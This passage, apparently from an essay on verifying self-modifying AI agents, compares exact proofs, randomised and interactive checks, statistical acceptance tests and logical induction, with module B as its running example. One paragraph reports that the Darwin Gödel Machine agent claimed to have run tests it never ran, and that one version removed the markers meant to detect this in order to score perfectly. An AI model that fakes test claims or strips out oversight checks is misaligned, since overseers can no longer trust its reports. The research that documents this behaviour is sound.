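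3. Otherwise, square the remainder and divide by n again, up to s − 1 times. If the remainder n − 1 appears, n passes. If it never does, n is not prime.

For n = 15, d is 7 and s is 1. For a = 2, 2⁷ = 128 leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, which is neither 1 nor 14. There are no squarings left, so 15 is not prime.

A prime always passes. If n is not prime, it passes for at most a quarter of the possible values of a. The chance that it passes 20 rounds with independent choices of a is therefore less than one in a trillion.

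This bound is available as soon as the test ends, and it holds for every n, even one chosen to be difficult, as long as whoever chose n could not influence the choice of a. An agent that searched through a million composite numbers for one that passes 20 rounds would have less than a one in a million chance of finding one. Searching weakens this test far less than it weakens a check that always wrongly passes the same inputs, because each extra round makes a false pass at least four times less likely.

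The bound applies to the chance that a composite number passes the test. The chance that a number that passes is composite also depends on how common primes are among the candidates. Easwaran's point about Goldbach's conjecture shows why the agent cannot simply test module B in the same way. A theorem guarantees that many values of a will expose any composite number, whereas a faulty module might have only one bad reading among 10¹⁰⁰.

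Interactive proofs extend randomised checking to many other claims. A weak checker uses random choices to question a powerful prover that it does not trust. Suppose the prover claims that two networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks which network it was. The prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they differ only in their labels, the shuffled copy contains no clue and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

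Protocols of this kind can in principle confirm claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long, such as a claim that B keeps its bound on a very large finite range of readings. But *Formalizing the presumption of independence* points out that the prover may then need an exponential amount of computation. The agent therefore avoids this work only if another machine can do it.

### Rewriting code on the strength of tests

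In practice, self-modifying systems mostly rely on tests. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with scores on programming tasks. The system is a coding agent that edits its own code. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks one to propose a change to itself, scores the result and adds it to the archive if it still works. During a run, its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

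In the same work, the researchers tried to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests that it had not run. They used markers in its records to detect false claims. One version removed the markers and got a perfect score, although the problem was still there.

The Statistical Gödel Machine, which Xuening Wu and colleagues proposed in 2025, addresses a different weakness of tests, which is that a worse version of a program can score higher by luck. It accepts a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement at a chosen level of confidence, and it divides a fixed total risk of error among all its tests. For example, if successive tests may wrongly accept a change with probabilities of at most 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, the chance of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. In their experiments, the system accepted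 a real improvement on one image-recognition task and rejected an apparent one on another.

The guarantee covers only the average score on the kind of input tested. A change could raise the average while adding a rare disaster.

For module B, suppose the agent draws a million readings at random from the machine's normal operation, and B never exceeds 100. If more than three readings in a million caused a failure, the probability of a clean run would be less than about 5%. The agent can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than three in a million. It still can't tell whether any particular untested reading would cause a failure, and the figure no longer applies if the machine's operating conditions change. Even three failures per million readings may be far too many if a single failure wrecks the machine.

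### When machines write the proofs

The agent has less need for these substitutes if exact proofs become easy to produce. Bursuc and colleagues, in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), gave ordinary language models 12,504 formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic solver fills in many of the proof steps, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in Lean, where the proof usually has to spell out more. On the simpler task of supplying proofs for existing Dafny programs, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

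These figures are for models from 2025, and newer models can probably do better. But a benchmark supplies the specification, whereas an agent that rewrites itself often has to write its own. A model that has trouble proving "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100" might instead prove that B keeps the bound on every reading below 10. The checker would rightly accept this proof, even though it doesn't cover the other readings.

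Cheap proofs would help an agent check every change itself, but the Löbian obstacle remains if it hands the checking over to a successor.

### Comparing the guarantees with logical induction

Each kind of evidence answers a slightly different question about module B:

| Evidence | What it assumes | What it bounds | When the bound applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proof | The axioms are consistent and the checker works | B's output on every reading | As soon as the agent has the proof |
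| Logical inductor's price | The axioms are consistent | Traders' gains, and through them the errors on long lists of claims | In the long run, with no computable date in general |
| Heuristic estimate | No missing argument would change the answer | Nothing in general; the average error for certain random networks | When the calculation ends, if the network is wide enough |
| Proofs weighed by length | Short proofs deserve more weight | Nothing about whether the sentence is true | No date |
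| Randomised or interactive check | The coin tosses are random and secret where necessary | The chance that a false claim passes | After a chosen number of rounds |
| Random tests | Future readings come from the same source as the tests | The proportion of readings that fail | After a chosen number of tests |

Logical induction makes weaker assumptions than most of the other methods, and it gives a probability to every sentence, including ones that no test or protocol covers. However, it doesn't guarantee a date by which those probabilities will be accurate. An agent that has to decide today can get a usable error bound from coin tosses or random tests, but only for a narrower claim than "for every x, B(x) ≤ 100".
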